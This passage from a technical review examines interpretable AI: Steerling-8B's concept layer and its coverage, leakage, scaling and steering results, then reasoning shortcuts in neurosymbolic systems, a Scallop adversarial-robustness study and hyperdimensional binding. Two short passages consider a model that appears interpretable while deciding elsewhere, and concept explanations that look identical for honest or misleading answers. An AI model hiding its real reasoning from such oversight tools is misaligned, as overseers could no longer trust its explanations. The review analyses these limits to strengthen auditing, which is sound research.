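| Residual | | 0.9 | −0.6 |
| **Logit** | | **7.3** | **5.9** |

A logit lead of 1.4 makes "deposit" about four times as likely as "keys". Deleting only the tenancy-law term lowers the logit for "deposit" by exactly 3.6.

Training adds three losses to the usual loss for wrong tokens. The concept loss compares the estimated strengths with the Atlas labels. The reconstruction loss trains the unknown concepts to cover what the known ones miss, so that little remains for the residual. The independence loss penalises correlation between k̂ and û. Training also sometimes drops the residual at random, which pushes the model to predict from the concepts alone.

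A weakness of the concept loss is that it can be low even when no single token identifies the concept, because Atlas labels whole chunks rather than single tokens. The model estimates the probability that a concept appears at least once in a chunk as 1 − Πₜ(1 − kₜ), where kₜ is the concept's strength at token t. This estimate reaches 0.95 if the strength is 0.95 at one token, but also if it is only 0.02 at each of 150 tokens, since 1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ is about 0.95.

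### Five conditions for a trustworthy explanation

Madsen and colleagues define an inherently interpretable model by five conditions. The definition is relative to a particular kind of explanation and set of interventions.

| Condition | What it requires | How Steerling-8B could meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The concept values are part of the computation that produces the output | By construction |
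| Agreement | The explanation predicts how much an intervention changes the logit, within a tolerance ξ | By construction, with ξ = 0, for edits to the final sum |
| Validity | Training has prepared the model for that kind of intervention | Through suitable training |
| Interpretation | Each concept's description is accurate | Only measurement can show it |
| Coverage | The concepts account for at least a share ζ of the prediction, and the rest is reported | Only measurement can show it |

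Interpretation means the same as grounding, and nativeness, agreement and validity together make up faithfulness. None of the conditions corresponds to specification, because the model comes with explanations but no property to prove.

The concept layer is native to the model in a weaker sense than the table suggests. Since ε is defined as whatever remains after subtracting the concepts, k̂ + û + ε always equals h, as Madsen and colleagues note in an appendix. Unless someone edits a concept, the output layer of the finished model receives exactly the numbers it would receive without the module. The decomposition would still be exact if random directions replaced all the concept directions, because the residual would absorb the difference. The same subtraction works on any ordinary language model. Exactness is therefore no evidence that the model relies on its concepts. For the deletion of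 a concept to take effect, the residual has to keep its old value, because recomputing it would add the deleted part back.

An earlier version of the design, described in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), avoided this problem by omitting the residual, so that every prediction had to pass through known or unknown concepts. Madsen and colleagues later compared the two designs in a model with about 1.5 billion parameters. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage, the model scored about 36% with a residual and 31% without it. Guessing gives 25%, so removing the residual eliminated nearly half of the model's improvement over guessing, and Madsen and colleagues kept it in their design.

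The decomposition is meaningful because training pushes the model to rely on the concepts for its predictions. Whether that worked depends on how much of those predictions the concepts account for.

### How much the concepts carry

Coverage is the share of a logit that comes from known and unknown concepts, calculated from the absolute sizes of its known, unknown and residual parts. For "deposit" these parts are 4.4, 2.0 and 0.9, so coverage is 6.4/7.3, or 88%. The real model averaged 85.1% after its main training, 87.6% after a second stage and 89.3% after it had learned to follow instructions. Madsen and colleagues give only a combined figure for known and unknown concepts, so it is unclear how much of the prediction comes from the known concepts alone.

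Concepts can account for a high share of the winning logit without determining which token wins, because the choice depends on the difference between two logits and many terms raise both by similar amounts. In the example, the known concepts add 0.2 more to the logit for "deposit" than to the one for "keys", the unknown concept adds 0.3 more to "keys", and the residual shifts the difference by 1.5 towards "deposit". Without the residual, "keys" would win by 6.5 to 6.4, even though the concepts account for 88% of the logit for "deposit". An auditor should therefore decompose the gap between the chosen token and its closest rivals, which takes the same arithmetic.

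Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the model's release in February, provides better evidence. It reports that removing the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several standard benchmarks. Removing the residual forces predictions through the concepts, so the small effect suggests that the residual is unlikely to usually determine the choice as it does in the example. But the test kept the unknown concepts. A test with only the named concepts would be more useful to an auditor, and Madsen and colleagues do not report one.

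Guide Labs names the unknown concepts after training, based on the tokens that each concept's direction promotes most. *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) lists some that are easy to recognise, including British spelling, the word "you" in six languages and broken Unicode characters. On a coherence score computed from the model's own numbers, most unknown concepts score between 0.20 and 0.30, and most known ones between 0.35 and 0.45. Madsen and colleagues criticise this practice of explaining a model after training. One advantage over a sparse autoencoder is that the directions are part of the model and were trained with it.

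### Whether the known concepts mean what their names say

Two measurements are relevant to whether the known concepts are grounded. In the first, Mistral Small rated how well the tokens that each concept promotes most match the concept's name. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5, which suggests that most concepts push the output towards roughly the right words.

The second concerns when a concept is active. Guide Labs reports that the model detects known concepts with an AUC of 96.2%. This is the probability that a text with the concept gets a higher score than a text without it, and guessing would give 50%. A detector with this AUC could still produce mostly false alarms for rare concepts. For example, it could find 90% of true cases but also flag 10% of the others. If a concept occurs in one chunk in 1,000, more than 99% of that detector's alarms would be false.

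Neither measurement rules out leakage, such as a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. To limit leakage, Madsen and colleagues fed the output layer true labels instead of the estimated strengths, always at first and then about half the time. They phased this out by the end of the second training stage, so the loss for wrong tokens could shape the strengths directly.

The concepts also have plenty of spare capacity. Identifying any token in the model's vocabulary takes at most 17 bits, but the choice of which 32 of the 33,732 concepts are active can convey more than 360, even if every strength is rounded to yes or no. The concept loss restricts the model's use of this capacity, but it is unknown by how much. None of the paper's four interpretability measures tests for leakage into the known concepts.

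### Does the cost grow with size?

To measure how the concept module affects scaling, Madsen and colleagues trained four families of models: left-to-right and diffusion models, each with and without the module. For each of several compute budgets, they found the model size with the lowest loss. They then fitted power laws in which the best size grows as C^a and the lowest loss changes as C^b, where C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training.

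| Family | Size exponent a | Loss exponent b |
|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | 0.528 | −0.060 |
| Left-to-right with concepts | 0.621 | −0.070 |
| Diffusion | 0.632 | −0.053 |
| Diffusion with concepts | 0.686 | −0.072 |

Madsen and colleagues describe the change as a small, fixed offset in the exponents and conclude that the loss penalty for interpretability doesn't grow with scale. But a fixed offset in the exponent changes the ratio between the models' losses as compute grows. With b = −0.060, ten times the compute lowers the loss by 12.9%, and with b = −0.070 by 14.9%. Taken literally, the fits imply that the concept models improve faster and would eventually overtake the ordinary ones. Madsen and colleagues don't believe this either, and attribute the steeper slope to the smallest concept models, which do badly because the concept module takes up most of their parameters.

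The experiments also cover a narrower range of compute than the paper's "three orders of magnitude" suggests. The ordinary models used from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations and the concept models from 10¹⁹ to 3.09 × 10²⁰, so the two groups overlap over only one order of magnitude. Steerling-8B itself took 7.6 × 10²², about 250 times the largest concept run in the series, and has no counterpart without the module. The claim that the module reduces performance only slightly at this size therefore rests on extrapolation. A curve fitted to the small models predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the actual loss was 2.72. That is reasonably accurate for such a long extrapolation, but it shows only that concept models scale predictably, not how much better an ordinary model would have done.

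The concept module makes up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest model and 4% in Steerling-8B. The share falls because the module grows in proportion to the width of the hidden state, while the transformer grows with the square of the width times the number of layers. Madsen and colleagues project a share below 1% for the largest models. This assumes that the concept library stays the same size, though they hope to expand it to millions of concepts.

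They also report that all four interpretability measures improve with compute. The extrapolations to Steerling-8B were close for three of them. For example, the predicted share of the logit from concepts was 91.5%, and the actual share was 87.6%. For the fourth, the independence loss, a fit based on compute alone predicted 2.16, so the actual value of 1.55 looks better than expected. But a second fit, which takes model size and amount of data separately and matches the small models more closely, predicted 0.62, which makes the result look much worse than expected. Instruction training then raised the loss to 2.86. The evidence that larger models separate known from unknown concepts more cleanly is therefore weak.

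### Comparison with other models

Madsen and colleagues also compared Steerling-8B with open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much compute. The table gives average scores on seven benchmarks for the base models and on a different set of six for the versions trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Base | Instruction-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
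| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The base model scores about 11% below the average of its peers, which fits the paper's description of it as competitive for its compute. The instruction-trained version scores 26% below. All the peers are small models from 2025 or earlier, so these comparisons don't show how a concept layer would affect a current frontier model.

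The table also doesn't isolate the effect of the concept layer. The models differ in data, compute and method, and Guide Labs made some choices that hurt performance but had nothing to do with concepts. The share of blanks in the training text rose too high in the later part of the main run, and the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by roughly a quarter from its peak. The corpus also contained little mathematics or code. A second training stage of 150 billion tokens corrected much of the problem, raising the MMLU score from about 30% to 46%. A better-managed run might have narrowed the gap, or an ordinary model trained on the same data might have done better still.

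### Steering

If a concept has a direction inside the model, adding that direction should make the model write about the concept. Guide Labs steers Steerling-8B by adding the direction to the hidden state at every blank position, in a chosen layer and every later layer. To suppress a concept, it subtracts the direction and lowers the logits of the tokens that the concept promotes.

Madsen and colleagues tested this on 72 randomly chosen concepts. Mistral Small gave each continuation two scores from 0 to 2, one for how strongly it expressed the concept and one for how well it read. The harmonic mean combines the two scores and is low if either one is low.

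| Method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Naming and describing the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering, after main training | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after second training stage | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering expresses the concept more strongly than prompting does, but the text reads worse. After the second training stage, the two methods perform about equally well overall, though prompting was tested only on the earlier version of the model. *Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) reports an earlier, larger test of 100 concepts with 20 prompts each. In that test, steering raised the concept score from 0.015 to 0.783 and lowered the quality score from 1.633 to 1.371.

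The later results cast doubt on Nguyen's claim that this control follows directly from the module's linear structure. After the main training, about a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly Guide Labs injected them. The linear structure was already in place, but the model had not been trained with injected directions and didn't respond to these. This was a failure of validity, one of the five conditions.

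Guide Labs therefore trained the model to respond to injected concepts. The training made four passes over about 400 million tokens, each with its own concept labels, and added one loss for ignoring an injected concept and another for failing to express it in words. In a shorter trial run, this raised the harmonic mean from 1.09 to 1.19 without lowering benchmark scores much. So the steering works partly because Guide Labs trained the model for it. Its effect also can't be predicted exactly, because an injected direction passes through more transformer layers before it reaches the final sum.

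Researchers also steer ordinary models, using directions that they extract after training. Madsen and colleagues argue that their own directions are better because the model already computes with them. This is plausible, but their experiments compare their steering to prompting, not to steering with extracted directions.

### What happens before the last step

The exact decomposition begins once the hidden state is complete. Everything before that, including the choice of which concepts to activate, happens in 32 ordinary transformer layers, which the design does not make easier to interpret. Madsen and colleagues call inherent interpretability a targeted guarantee for particular questions and say they do not claim that the entire model is understandable.

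How much this matters depends on what an auditor wants to know. If the model completes "12 × 13 =" with 156, a list of concepts headed by "multiplication" is accurate, but it would be just as accurate if the answer were 146. The cause of the model producing one digit rather than another lies in the concepts' strengths, the unknown concepts or the layers below. Most concepts in the library are topics, so they show what a passage is about better than they show why the model wrote it. The model would presumably show the same tenancy-law concept whether it had worked out an honest answer about tenancy law or a misleading one.

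In *simulus shortform*, the LessWrong commenter simulus raised a related objection soon after the release. The comment describes the module as roughly a sparse autoencoder placed before the output layer, with a loss that matches its features to labels. It argues that training a model on the tool meant to inspect it could make the model look interpretable while its real decisions happen elsewhere. This goes too far as a claim about the final sum, since the benchmarks that Guide Labs ran without the residual show that the concept terms do contribute to predictions. But the objection is hard to dismiss for the layers below, because the transformer could select a word first and then activate whichever concepts produce it, and the concept list would look the same.

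Guide Labs is less cautious in its proposals for oversight than in its technical paper. Its *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) recommends auditing a harmful output by finding the concepts behind it and the training documents that shaped it, and then suppressing those concepts. But to find documents, the model searches for chunks of training text that resemble the output, using a second model's embeddings. Madsen and colleagues say explicitly that the results show similarity and not influence, so a document that the search returns may have had no effect on the output.

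The benchmark, coverage and steering results all come from researchers at Guide Labs, which has a commercial interest in them. The company has raised $9 million from investors, according to Classmethod's *Can You See What's Inside?*, an outside developer's account of running the model on a desktop machine. In *Introducing Clarity*, Plant and Guo (2026) announced a platform built on Steerling-8B and invited partners to get in touch. Guide Labs has released the weights and the code for running the model but not the code for training it, so repeating the scaling experiments would mean rebuilding much of the system. Anyone can still test the finished model. Removing the unknown concepts and the residual would show how well the model performs with only the named concepts, and rounding the concept strengths to yes or no would show how much of that performance depends on leakage.

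## Learned symbols inside logic programs, and how their meanings go wrong

Concept bottleneck models and Steerling-8B learn their concepts from labels supplied by a person or another model. Other systems replace most of those labels with rules. A person writes a logic program, which is a list of if-then statements connecting the concepts to the final answer. Training then adjusts a network until the concepts it recognises lead to the right answers. Anyone can read the rules, and the system computes its answers with them, so the design largely ensures faithfulness. It doesn't ensure grounding, because training checks only the answers, and the network can reach a right answer while misreading the concepts.

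### Learning to read digits from their sums

The standard example is adding handwritten digits. Each training example is a pair of images labeled with the sum of their digits, but not with the digits themselves. *DeepProbLog* (2018) introduced a language for such tasks, in which a logical rule can call a neural network. The addition program in *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019) has a single rule: Z is the sum of two images if each image shows a digit and the two digits add up to Z. The network supplies the probability that an image shows each digit from 0 to 9.

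The program finds the probability of a sum by adding up the probabilities of all the digit pairs that produce it. For an input x, concept values c and an answer y,

p(y | x) = Σ_c p(c | x) · [c gives y],

where the bracket is 1 if the rules derive y from c and 0 otherwise. Training raises the logarithm of this probability for the recorded answer. The formula contains only sums and products, so it is differentiable, meaning that one can calculate how a small change in each of the network's outputs would change the result.

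Suppose that only the digits 0, 1 and 2 exist, the recorded sum is 3, and the untrained network gives these probabilities:

| | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left image | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Right image | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Two pairs produce 3. The pair (1, 2) has probability 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, and (2, 1) has 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, so the sum has probability 0.41. The first pair accounts for 85% of that. For the left image, the gradient of this training step is the same as if the image had been labelled "1" with 85% weight and "2" with 15%. The logic turns a label for the sum into labels for the digits, but the weights of those labels come from the network's current predictions. If the left image is a 2, only other training pairs can correct the error.

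This method needs less data than learning sums directly. An ordinary network has to learn 100 combinations of digits, while DeepProbLog's network only has to recognise ten digits. However, the reasoning is slow on large tasks, even though DeepProbLog rewrites the sum over possible combinations in a more compact form. Five images already have 100,000 combinations. *Scallop* (2023) describes a language that saves work by keeping only the k most likely ways of deriving each answer. For example, ten pairs of digits add up to 9, and with k = 3 Scallop uses only the three most likely pairs.

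### Answers that leave the meanings open

Suppose the images show only 0s and 1s, and the rule is XOR, which gives 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. A network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 answers every example correctly, because swapping both bits never changes whether they differ. More data would not correct this error. It is called a reasoning shortcut, a wrong assignment of meanings to symbols that still gives correct final answers.

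The same thing can happen with a driving rule that requires a car to stop for a pedestrian or a red light. Suppose the network has learned to output the symbol "red light" for both and never outputs "pedestrian". The car still stops whenever it should. An engineer then reuses the network in an ambulance and adds a rule that lets the ambulance pass a red light in an emergency if no pedestrian is on the road.

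| Scene | Symbol switched on | Car | Ambulance in an emergency | Correct for the ambulance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road | none | go | go | go |
| Red light | red light | stop | go | go |
| Pedestrian | red light | stop | **go** | stop |
| Both | red light | stop | **go** | stop |

Both the old and new rules are correct. The car's explanations were wrong even before the rule changed, since it would stop for a child on a crossing but record a red light as the reason. Leakage requires a concept's score to have room for extra information, but a reasoning shortcut can occur even when every symbol is strictly yes or no.

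### Counting the meanings that fit

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, turned this problem into a count. Let g be the true concept values in an input, and let α be the map from true values to the values that the network reports. Let β be the function by which the rules turn concept values into an answer. The network's answer is then β(α(g)), and the correct answer is β(g). The number of maps that fit the training data is

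Σ_α [β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g that occurs in the data].

The intended map, which leaves every value unchanged, always fits, and every other map in the count is a shortcut. The formula assumes that each input determines its concept values and that those values determine the answer.

For XOR, each of the four combinations of bits can map to any of the four, giving 4⁴ = 256 maps. The combinations 00 and 11 both give the answer 0, so each can map to either of them, and the same goes for 01 and 10. That leaves 2² × 2² = 16 maps that give the right answers, 15 of which are shortcuts. If the network has to read each bit separately, the only shortcut left is swapping 0 and 1. In the driving example, three of the four combinations mean "stop" and one means "go", so 3³ × 1 = 27 maps give the right answers. If the rule also requires a green light before the car may go, seven of eight combinations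 mean "stop", and the number rises to 7⁷ × 1 = 823,543.

When the rules give each combination of symbol values a different answer, only the intended map fits the data, provided that the network can learn any map and the data contain every combination. For two bits a and b, the rule 2a + b gives four different answers, from 0 to 3, but the rule "a or b" gives the same answer for three of the four combinations. Most useful rules are like "a or b", because they are meant to reduce many situations to a few decisions.

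Restricting the network can make up for an ambiguous rule. If the same network reads both images in the addition task, one at a time, and the training data contain every pair of digits, then it must learn to read each digit correctly. Two images of the same digit d have the sum 2d, so the network can get these pairs right only by reading d as d. This argument fails for XOR because 00 and 11 have the same answer. It also fails when the data have gaps. If the only training examples are 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, a network can read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and still get both sums right.

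A network's outputs are probabilities, so it could also mix several maps. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) reviews a theorem that covers this case. Every model that fits the answers perfectly has the intended meanings if only the intended map fits and if mixing two sets of concept values with different answers always makes the system less certain. DeepProbLog meets the second condition. The theorem assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit, so a designer can use it to check whether a task is safe in principle, but not whether a particular trained network is safe.

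Designers can run the count before they train anything. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) provides a tool called countrss, which writes the conditions on α as a logical formula and estimates how many solutions it has. The computation can grow very quickly with the size of the task. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) proves that deciding whether a task has no shortcuts is coNP-complete and that finding the smallest set of extra constraints to remove them is NP-hard. It also shows that a quick test, checking whether any two concept values can be swapped, can miss shortcuts.

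### How often networks take shortcuts

Even when the intended meanings fit the data, training often finds a shortcut instead. Marconato and colleagues trained three kinds of system until they had 30 nearly perfect runs of each: DeepProbLog; Semantic Loss, which uses the rules only as a penalty during training; and Logic Tensor Networks, which give each statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1. On XOR with three bits, every run of every system had learned a shortcut. On digit addition, the share was between 83% and 100%, although the data contained every pair of digits.

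When the systems read each bit or digit separately, the share fell to zero on both tasks. The XOR result differs from the example above because the task used three bits instead of two. Three-bit XOR gives 1 when the number of 1s is odd. If the same network reads each bit and swaps 0 and 1, an odd number of 1s becomes even, so the answers are wrong.

Separate reading was not enough on harder tasks. The table shows DeepProbLog's F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms into a number from 0 to 100.

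| Task and training | Answers | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Sums of two even or two odd digits | 85.1 | 0.1 |
| … with concept labels | 84.9 | 0.1 |
| … with concept labels and an entropy term | 91.9 | 88.0 |
| … with a reconstruction term as well | 95.4 | 96.2 |
| Three pairs of digits, sums only | 68.1 | 0.0 |
| … products only | 100.0 | 37.6 |
| … sums and products together | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Driving scenes | 71.4 | 39.4 |
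| … with concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |

In the even-and-odd task, the training data contained only 16 of the 100 possible digit pairs, so a network can read a 4 as 5 and an 8 as 7 and still get the correct sum of 12. Semantic Loss scored 99.3 on answers but 0.2 on concepts, which shows that a network can give nearly perfect answers while getting almost all of its symbols wrong.

The driving task uses real dashboard photographs, 21 yes-or-no concepts and four possible actions. It is the most realistic of these tests and the hardest to interpret, because a low concept score can also result from poor perception. But adding concept labels raised the concept score by 21 points and lowered the answer score by three. The network could evidently recognise the concepts much better than it did when trained on answers alone, because that training did not reward recognising them.

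### Remedies

**Concept labels** are the most direct remedy, and Bortolotti and colleagues call them the only general and certain one. They are certain to work only if they cover every concept in every combination. The driving task's 21 concepts have about two million combinations, although many never occur on a road. The labels also have to be correct. Many of the driving dataset's left-turn labels marked concepts as absent when they were present, and the network's left-turn concepts stayed poor even with supervision.

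**Using several tasks at once** works like using a longer rule, because a map has to satisfy all of them. Sums and products together left no shortcut in the digit experiment, but other combinations of tasks can leave one. For example, if a network is given 4 + 5 and 3 + 2 and has to output the sum and whether the first digit is larger, it can read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 4 and 2 as 1 and still get every answer right.

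**Extra training terms** need no labels. An entropy term pushes the network to use all its symbols about equally often, and a reconstruction term trains a second network to redraw the image from the symbols, which is hard if two digits share a symbol. Both terms discourage the network from merging concepts but don't prevent it from swapping them, because if it consistently maps 0 to "1" and 1 to "0", the second network can still redraw both digits.

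Labelling a few examples may be a good compromise between full labelling and none. Marconato and colleagues report in their 2025 overview that one labelled example per concept can exclude as many shortcuts as full labelling, as long as examples of each concept form a separate cluster in the network's activations. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) uses one labelled example per concept. According to the overview, however, neither this method nor full concept labelling prevents every shortcut on driving scenes.

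Other recent work changes how the network connects to the logic. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) ties each network output to exactly one logical statement and reports fewer shortcuts on variants of the digit tasks. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) adds background knowledge about how concepts relate, which favours some interpretations of the concepts over others without any concept labels.

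**Flagging ambiguity** leaves the shortcuts in place and warns the user about them. In *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*, Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024) train five to ten networks in turn, rewarding each for getting the answers right while classifying the concepts differently from the others. One network may classify pedestrians as red lights and another the reverse, so their averaged prediction is uncertain for both. The average stays confident for green lights because all the networks classify them correctly.

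Without BEARS, a model's confidence in its concepts is misleading. On a set of digit sums that determines the meaning of 0 but no other digit, DeepProbLog got over 90% of sums right but only about 43% of digits. Its confidence and accuracy differed by an average of 2 percentage points for sums and 69 for digits. BEARS reduced the gap for digits to 37 points, and on driving scenes it reduced the gap for concepts from 84 points to 58. Despite these large improvements, users still couldn't rely on a confident concept prediction. BEARS may be more useful for deciding what to label. On a puzzle with coloured shapes, 50 labels chosen by BEARS raised concept accuracy above 90%, while accuracy levelled off at about 75% with randomly chosen labels.

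Many systems can't represent this kind of uncertainty with a single network, because they give each concept its own independent probability. Suppose an XOR system is given 1 and 0 and should be evenly split between the readings 10 and 01. With independent probabilities, each bit must be 50% likely to be 1, so the system also puts 25% on 00 and 25% on 11, which both give the wrong answer. An ensemble avoids this by averaging its members' probabilities for whole readings. NeSyDM, a newer system covered in the 2025 overview, avoids it with one diffusion model that fills in the concepts over several steps, and it does at least as well as BEARS.

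### The Scallop assurance study

Advocates expect logic to make a system more dependable in other ways too, for example under attack. Richards, Yaros and colleagues tested this for Scallop in *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms* (February 2025). They built pairs of models around the same kind of image or sound network, where one model computed its answer with neural layers and the other with a Scallop program.

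The attacker had full access to the model, including its rules, and searched for tiny changes to the input that would make the model fail. In most image tasks, no pixel could change by more than 3% of the brightness range. The attack's success is the share of the model's accuracy that it removes. The Scallop figures below are for k = 3.

| Task | Accuracy: neural | Accuracy: Scallop | Attack success: neural | Attack success: Scallop |
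|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits | 98.4% | 98.6% | 8.0% | 4.5% |
| Sum of five digits | 28.3% | 96.3% | 99.1% | 10.4% |
| Count the 3s and 4s in five images | 97.5% | 98.1% | 31.4% | 9.0% |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 77.2% | 71.3% | 97.2% | 94.3% |
| Leaf species | 86.3% | 81.8% | 60.0% | 70.5% |
| Spoken words | 86.2% | 84.8% | 66.4% | 86.9% |
| Connected dots (Pathfinder) | 72.6% | 73.4% | 71.3% | 99.0% |

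Logic helped when the task was arithmetic or counting. The clearest case is counting 3s and 4s, where both models were about equally accurate before the attack, but the attack did over three times as much damage to the neural one. The five-digit sums are weaker evidence, despite the more dramatic result, because the neural model had never learned that task. Scallop's advantage with limited data followed a similar pattern. With 5% of the training data, it got 91.7% of three-digit sums right, compared with 17.8% for the neural model, but on CIFAR-10 it scored 30.1%, compared with 41.1%.

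On the other tasks, the rules only described categories. For CIFAR-10, they defined each object by concepts such as "has wheels" and "has wings", but a photograph of an aeroplane in flight may show no wheels. Leaf and speech models with rules were more vulnerable than those without. Richards and colleagues conclude that differentiable reasoning doesn't by itself bring higher assurance. They found one benefit for speech. With k = 20, the gap in accuracy between well-represented and under-represented groups of speakers was 2.6 percentage points, compared with 6.5 for the neural model. With k = 3, however, the gap was 11.2 points.

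The Pathfinder task is to decide whether a path connects two dots in a 32 × 32 image. The Scallop model's network predicted which of 1,024 possible dots and 1,984 possible links between neighbouring pixels were present, and the model then applied logical rules to find a connected route. When Richards and colleagues plotted these predictions over the images, the predictions didn't match the actual dots and lines. The network had predicted the same small circuit in the same place every time, and switched a single dot on or off to make the rules return yes or no.

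This model was as accurate as the neural one, but the attack destroyed 97% to 99% of its accuracy, depending on k, compared with 71% for the neural model. Richards and colleagues infer that shortcuts make a model easier to attack. That is plausible, since an attacker has to flip only one dot, but the evidence comes from one task and includes no Scallop model that solved Pathfinder properly. The leaf and speech models were also more vulnerable than their neural counterparts, although nobody reported a shortcut in them. The case for inspecting the symbols is stronger, because plotting them exposed a problem that the model's accuracy did not reveal. The problem was easy to see because each symbol referred to a place in the image. In the driving example, someone would need labelled photographs to notice the error.

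The study came from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, which published a follow-up in November. *NeuroSymbolic Approaches as a Vector for Assured Artificial Intelligence* (Ly, Richards and colleagues, 2025) used ISED, which learns from sampled runs of a program and so doesn't need the program to be differentiable. On two sets of aerial images of aircraft, it was slightly less accurate than ordinary networks, at 89.7% against 92.1% on one set and 91.1% against 92.5% on the other, but analysts could trace a wrong answer to the attribute that the network had misread. Whether this is worth the lower accuracy depends on whether the attributes have their intended meanings.

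### What the rules guarantee

DeepProbLog gives probability zero to any answer that contradicts the rules, given the network's symbols. This holds for every image, even those unlike anything in the training data. The driving system will therefore always stop when its network is certain of a pedestrian or a red light. Semantic Loss doesn't guarantee this, because it doesn't use the rules after training.

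As with the knee model's bone spurs, however, the guarantee covers only what the network reports. A verification tool that uses the network's own "pedestrian" symbol to define a property would repeat the network's mistakes. The rules don't protect against an attacker either. If a small change to the image makes the network miss a pedestrian, the rules will correctly derive "go".

A shortcut does no harm if the user needs only accurate answers and the rules and conditions stay the same. It becomes dangerous when the rules change. Guo and colleagues say that one of the main advantages of symbolic oversight is the ability to fix a system by editing a rule. But an edit can separate two concepts that the old rules treated alike, and the network may never have learned to tell them apart.

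Before making such an edit, engineers should list the concepts that the new rule separates and test them on labelled inputs. For the ambulance, the inputs would be photographs of pedestrians with no red light showing. If the network misses no pedestrians in 3,000 such photographs, then by the 3/*n* rule its error rate is below 0.1% at 95% confidence, for scenes like those in the sample.

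## Reading a language model's states as roles and fillers

DeepProbLog and Steerling-8B use symbols that their designers chose before training and gave a fixed place in the network. Most language models have no such place, so researchers who want a symbolic description have to find it in the activations that ordinary training produced. They often start by assuming that an activation is a sum of vectors (lists of numbers), one for each concept present. Such a sum shows which concepts are present but not how they are related.

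### The binding problem

Suppose a model represents "cats" as (2, 1), "chase" as (4, 0) and "dogs" as (1, 3), and represents a sentence as the sum of its words. "Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" then both come out as (7, 4), because order doesn't affect a sum. The same problem arises for 4 − 7 and 7 − 4, and for a payment from account A to account B and one from B to A. Language models usually get such distinctions right, so their activations must contain more than an unordered sum. Cognitive scientists use the term "binding problem" for the question of how a network ties each element to its position.

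If a model learned a separate vector for every combination, such as "cats as subject", it would need five million vectors to cover 50,000 words in 100 grammatical positions, and nothing would connect "cats as subject" with "cats as object". It would need far fewer if it had one vector for each position (the role) and one for each element (the filler), and combined them by a fixed rule. Tensor product representations and hyperdimensional computing, also called vector symbolic architectures, supply such rules.

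### Arithmetic with random vectors

In the simplest kind of hyperdimensional computing, every concept gets a hypervector, a long random list of +1s and −1s, which is stored in a table called the codebook. The similarity of two hypervectors is their cosine, which here equals the share of entries that match minus the share that differ. Identical vectors have a cosine of 1. Two random ones match in about half their entries, so their cosine is close to 0, with a typical deviation of 1/√D for vectors of D entries. That is 0.1 for 100 entries and 0.016 for 4,096. If each vector has a few thousand entries, a codebook can therefore hold thousands of concepts whose vectors are almost unrelated to one another.

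*Binding*, written ⊙, multiplies the matching entries of two vectors. If Mexico is (+1, −1, −1, +1) and peso is (−1, −1, +1, +1), then Mexico ⊙ peso is (−1, +1, −1, +1). *Unbinding* multiplies this result by Mexico again, which returns peso because every entry of Mexico times itself is 1.

*Bundling* adds vectors. A record of two countries and their currencies is

R = (Denmark ⊙ krone) + (Mexico ⊙ peso).

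To look up Mexico's currency, unbind Mexico from the record:

Mexico ⊙ R = (Mexico ⊙ Denmark ⊙ krone) + peso.

The first term resembles no concept in the codebook and acts as random noise. The dot product of the result and peso is about D, since peso contributes exactly D and the noise nearly cancels. Half of the result's entries are 0 and the rest are +2 or −2, so their squares average 2 and the vector's length is √(2D). The length of peso is √D. The cosine is therefore D / (√(2D) × √D) = 1/√2, or about 0.71, while every other concept scores close to 0. With n pairs in the record, the cosine falls to 1/√n, which is 0.32 for ten pairs and 0.1 for a hundred.

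Many designs then replace each entry of the sum with its sign, so that the record is again a list of +1s and −1s. In the two-pair record, half of the entries are 0 and have no sign, so an arbitrary rule must set them, for example to −1. Mexico ⊙ R then matches peso in only three quarters of the entries, and the cosine drops to 0.5. The original sum can't be recovered, because a −1 may come from two terms that were both −1 or from two that cancelled out.

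Multiplication also ignores order, so Denmark ⊙ krone equals krone ⊙ Denmark, and the record doesn't show which of the two is the country. For a sentence, one can instead bind each word to a hypervector for its role, so that (subject ⊙ cats) + (verb ⊙ chase) + (object ⊙ dogs) differs from the record for "dogs chase cats".

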